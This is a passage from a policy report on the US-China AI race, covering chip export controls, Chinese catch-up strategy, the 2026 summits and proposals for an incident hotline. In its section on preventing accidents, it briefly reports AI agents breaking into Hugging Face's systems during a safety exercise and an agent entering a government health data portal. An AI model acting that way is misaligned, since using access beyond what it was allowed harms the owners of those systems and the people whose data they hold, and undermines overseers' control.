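Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known argument for a large lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies should get clearly ahead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that agreed to support it.

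*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) explains why chips matter so much to this plan. It predicts that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips, and that China has enough talented engineers to do it if it can get the chips. Both countries would then have such AI. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

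In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gives a different reason, that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. If American companies were seven months ahead and spent three extra months testing each new generation of models, while Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would fall to four months after one generation and one month after two. A two-year lead would still be eighteen months after two such delays. Anthropic also argued for a large lead in a 2026 essay about the world of 2028. In September of that year, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

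Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument about time does not depend on the company's motives. The argument's main weakness is that a lead improves safety only if companies use it to work on safety, and a company far ahead of China may still hurry because another American company is close behind. A worse problem for the argument about lasting superiority is that the prospect of such a lead could provoke a preventive attack.

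Other critics doubt that the two countries are running a single race. Colin Kahl, who held Colby's job under Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND argue in *The Real AI Race* (2025) that the United States also has to get AI into use at home and persuade other countries to adopt American systems. The technology analyst Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, one of the three writers who predicted mutual sabotage over superintelligence, warned in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI. They thought China was concentrating on putting existing AI to work. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China's government is racing towards AGI, and fears that American claims to the contrary could provoke such a race.

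These critics are probably right about what China's government has mostly done so far. Their case is weaker as a forecast. If AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, China could change its priorities within months, and a large American lead in chips would matter far more than it does now. However, trying for the largest possible lead has drawbacks even if that never happens. It has encouraged China to spend heavily on domestic chips and has deprived American companies of sales.

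Nobody knows how much the chip controls have slowed China down. The controls were in force for the whole period over which the average delay of seven months was calculated, so that figure doesn't show what the delay would have been without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Early in 2025 DeepSeek still released a reasoning model that came close to the best American one then on public sale. It had trained the base model on about 2,000 of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia sold to China before the rules changed in 2023.

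### Chinese plans for catching up

China's basic AI strategy is older than the American controls. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to be worth more than a trillion yuan. Under the plan, China would also become a leading centre of AI innovation, but the Chinese phrase can mean either "the world's main centre" or "a major world centre". The first reading implies overtaking the United States, while the second would allow the two countries to share the lead.

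Chinese leaders admit that they are behind. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi told officials to face up to the gap and redouble their efforts, and called for self-reliance in chips and basic software. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, put more weight on the use of AI. It set targets for AI agents and devices with built-in AI to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. If the government expected AGI to decide the competition soon, it would probably have set more of its targets in research.

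The Chinese government has supported domestic chipmakers with funding and restrictions on foreign chips. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. This response to the American lead has a drawback, since Chinese chips are slower and harder to program, but Huawei's domestic sales help fund its next chips.

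Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. They have rented American chips in overseas data centres, which the November rules are meant to stop, and smugglers have supplied others. By May 2026 the White House was accusing Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. American companies complain in particular that Chinese developers train models on answers from American models. It is difficult to establish how much this has helped, because Chinese engineers have also published original methods that Americans then adopted.

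Chinese open-weight releases make the American lead less valuable without closing it. A foreign company that can run a good Chinese model at little cost has less reason to pay for a slightly better American one, and its engineers get used to Chinese tools. China's AI Plus plan supports open-source development, though the companies have their own motives: Liang has said that DeepSeek publishes its work partly to attract talented staff. The government could still change its mind about open weights if Chinese companies took the lead, since a country gives away more by publishing when it is ahead than when it is catching up.

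China objects most openly to the American lead in its proposals for global rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies and export barriers to hold others back. In July 2025, three days after the American action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again called for the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At the UN, the United States has one vote among many and cannot use its advantage in chips to get its way.

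China has also restricted supplies to its rivals when it could. In October 2025 it announced that exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and much electronic equipment, would need its permission, with case-by-case review of those meant for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the measure for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. The threat gave China something to trade and showed that its leaders are willing to disrupt the industry behind the American lead, at least to bargain.

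Chinese experts who speak to foreign audiences usually say competition is tolerable if it has limits. According to 吳's *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*, the former ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai said in November 2026 that AI could be mainly a field of cooperation, and that competition could be moderate instead of zero-sum. He urged both governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested in May that they keep disputes over chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. Neither man asks China to accept being second. Sun's advice would let the talks go ahead without removing the chip controls, which are the main tool the United States uses to stay ahead.

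China therefore tolerates the American lead in that it has not used force against it, but its spending, its 2030 goal and its refusal to depend on Nvidia all show that it does not intend to stay behind. It can be patient as long as its models are only months behind and it expects its chips to improve. McGuire similarly said, in a discussion that VOA covered, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates talks on cooperation.

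### The summits of 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that the two countries should work together on its development and governance. Bessent described a narrower aim, saying they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. The United States might have to discuss who gets to develop AI under the Chinese wording, whereas Bessent's version would have the two strongest AI powers cooperate against third parties.

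US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another round in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly the same terms, and neither defined an incident, but they used different names for the subject. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it "super intelligence" and claimed that both sides had agreed to use that name.

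On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two governments to use their next meeting to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in charge of them. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

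Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. Xi and Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If China understands the new agreement as Bessent does, it would extend that promise to many more weapons.

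Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any for fear of losing the American lead. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At the same summit he rejected any "globalist regulation". These positions may be consistent if he means an informal arrangement between two leaders rather than rules that an international body could enforce.

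The presidents' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the officials' next session would be on 27 November, after the one Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired in September. It is unclear whether the November session took place. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

### Preventing accidents and sharing the lead

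Both governments can want a channel for communicating about AI incidents, whatever they think of the American lead. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, China might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a breach was not deliberate.

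Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a hotline would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly. A government might be slow to report an accident that revealed how advanced its systems were, so Triolo expects the hotline to last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

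None of this would change who is ahead. Unlike the missile agreements of 1972, the AI agreements of 2026 contain no limits, whether on models, chips or data centres. The United States also tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The closest thing to sharing is Bessent's proposal to compare testing methods. This could help Chinese companies make safer models, and perhaps slightly more capable ones, but American companies already publish much of their work on testing. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared requirements of that kind would slow both countries a little without closing the gap.

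The American lead may be what makes the talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve them, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, American support for the talks could weaken as China catches up, just when a misunderstanding would become more dangerous. A president who believed China was about to take the lead would find it harder to defend sharing information with it, and would face more pressure to consider the kinds of intervention Stokes wants officials to study. The incident channel would be more likely to survive such a change if technical staff had already used it for several minor accidents, because each government would have seen the other tell the truth.
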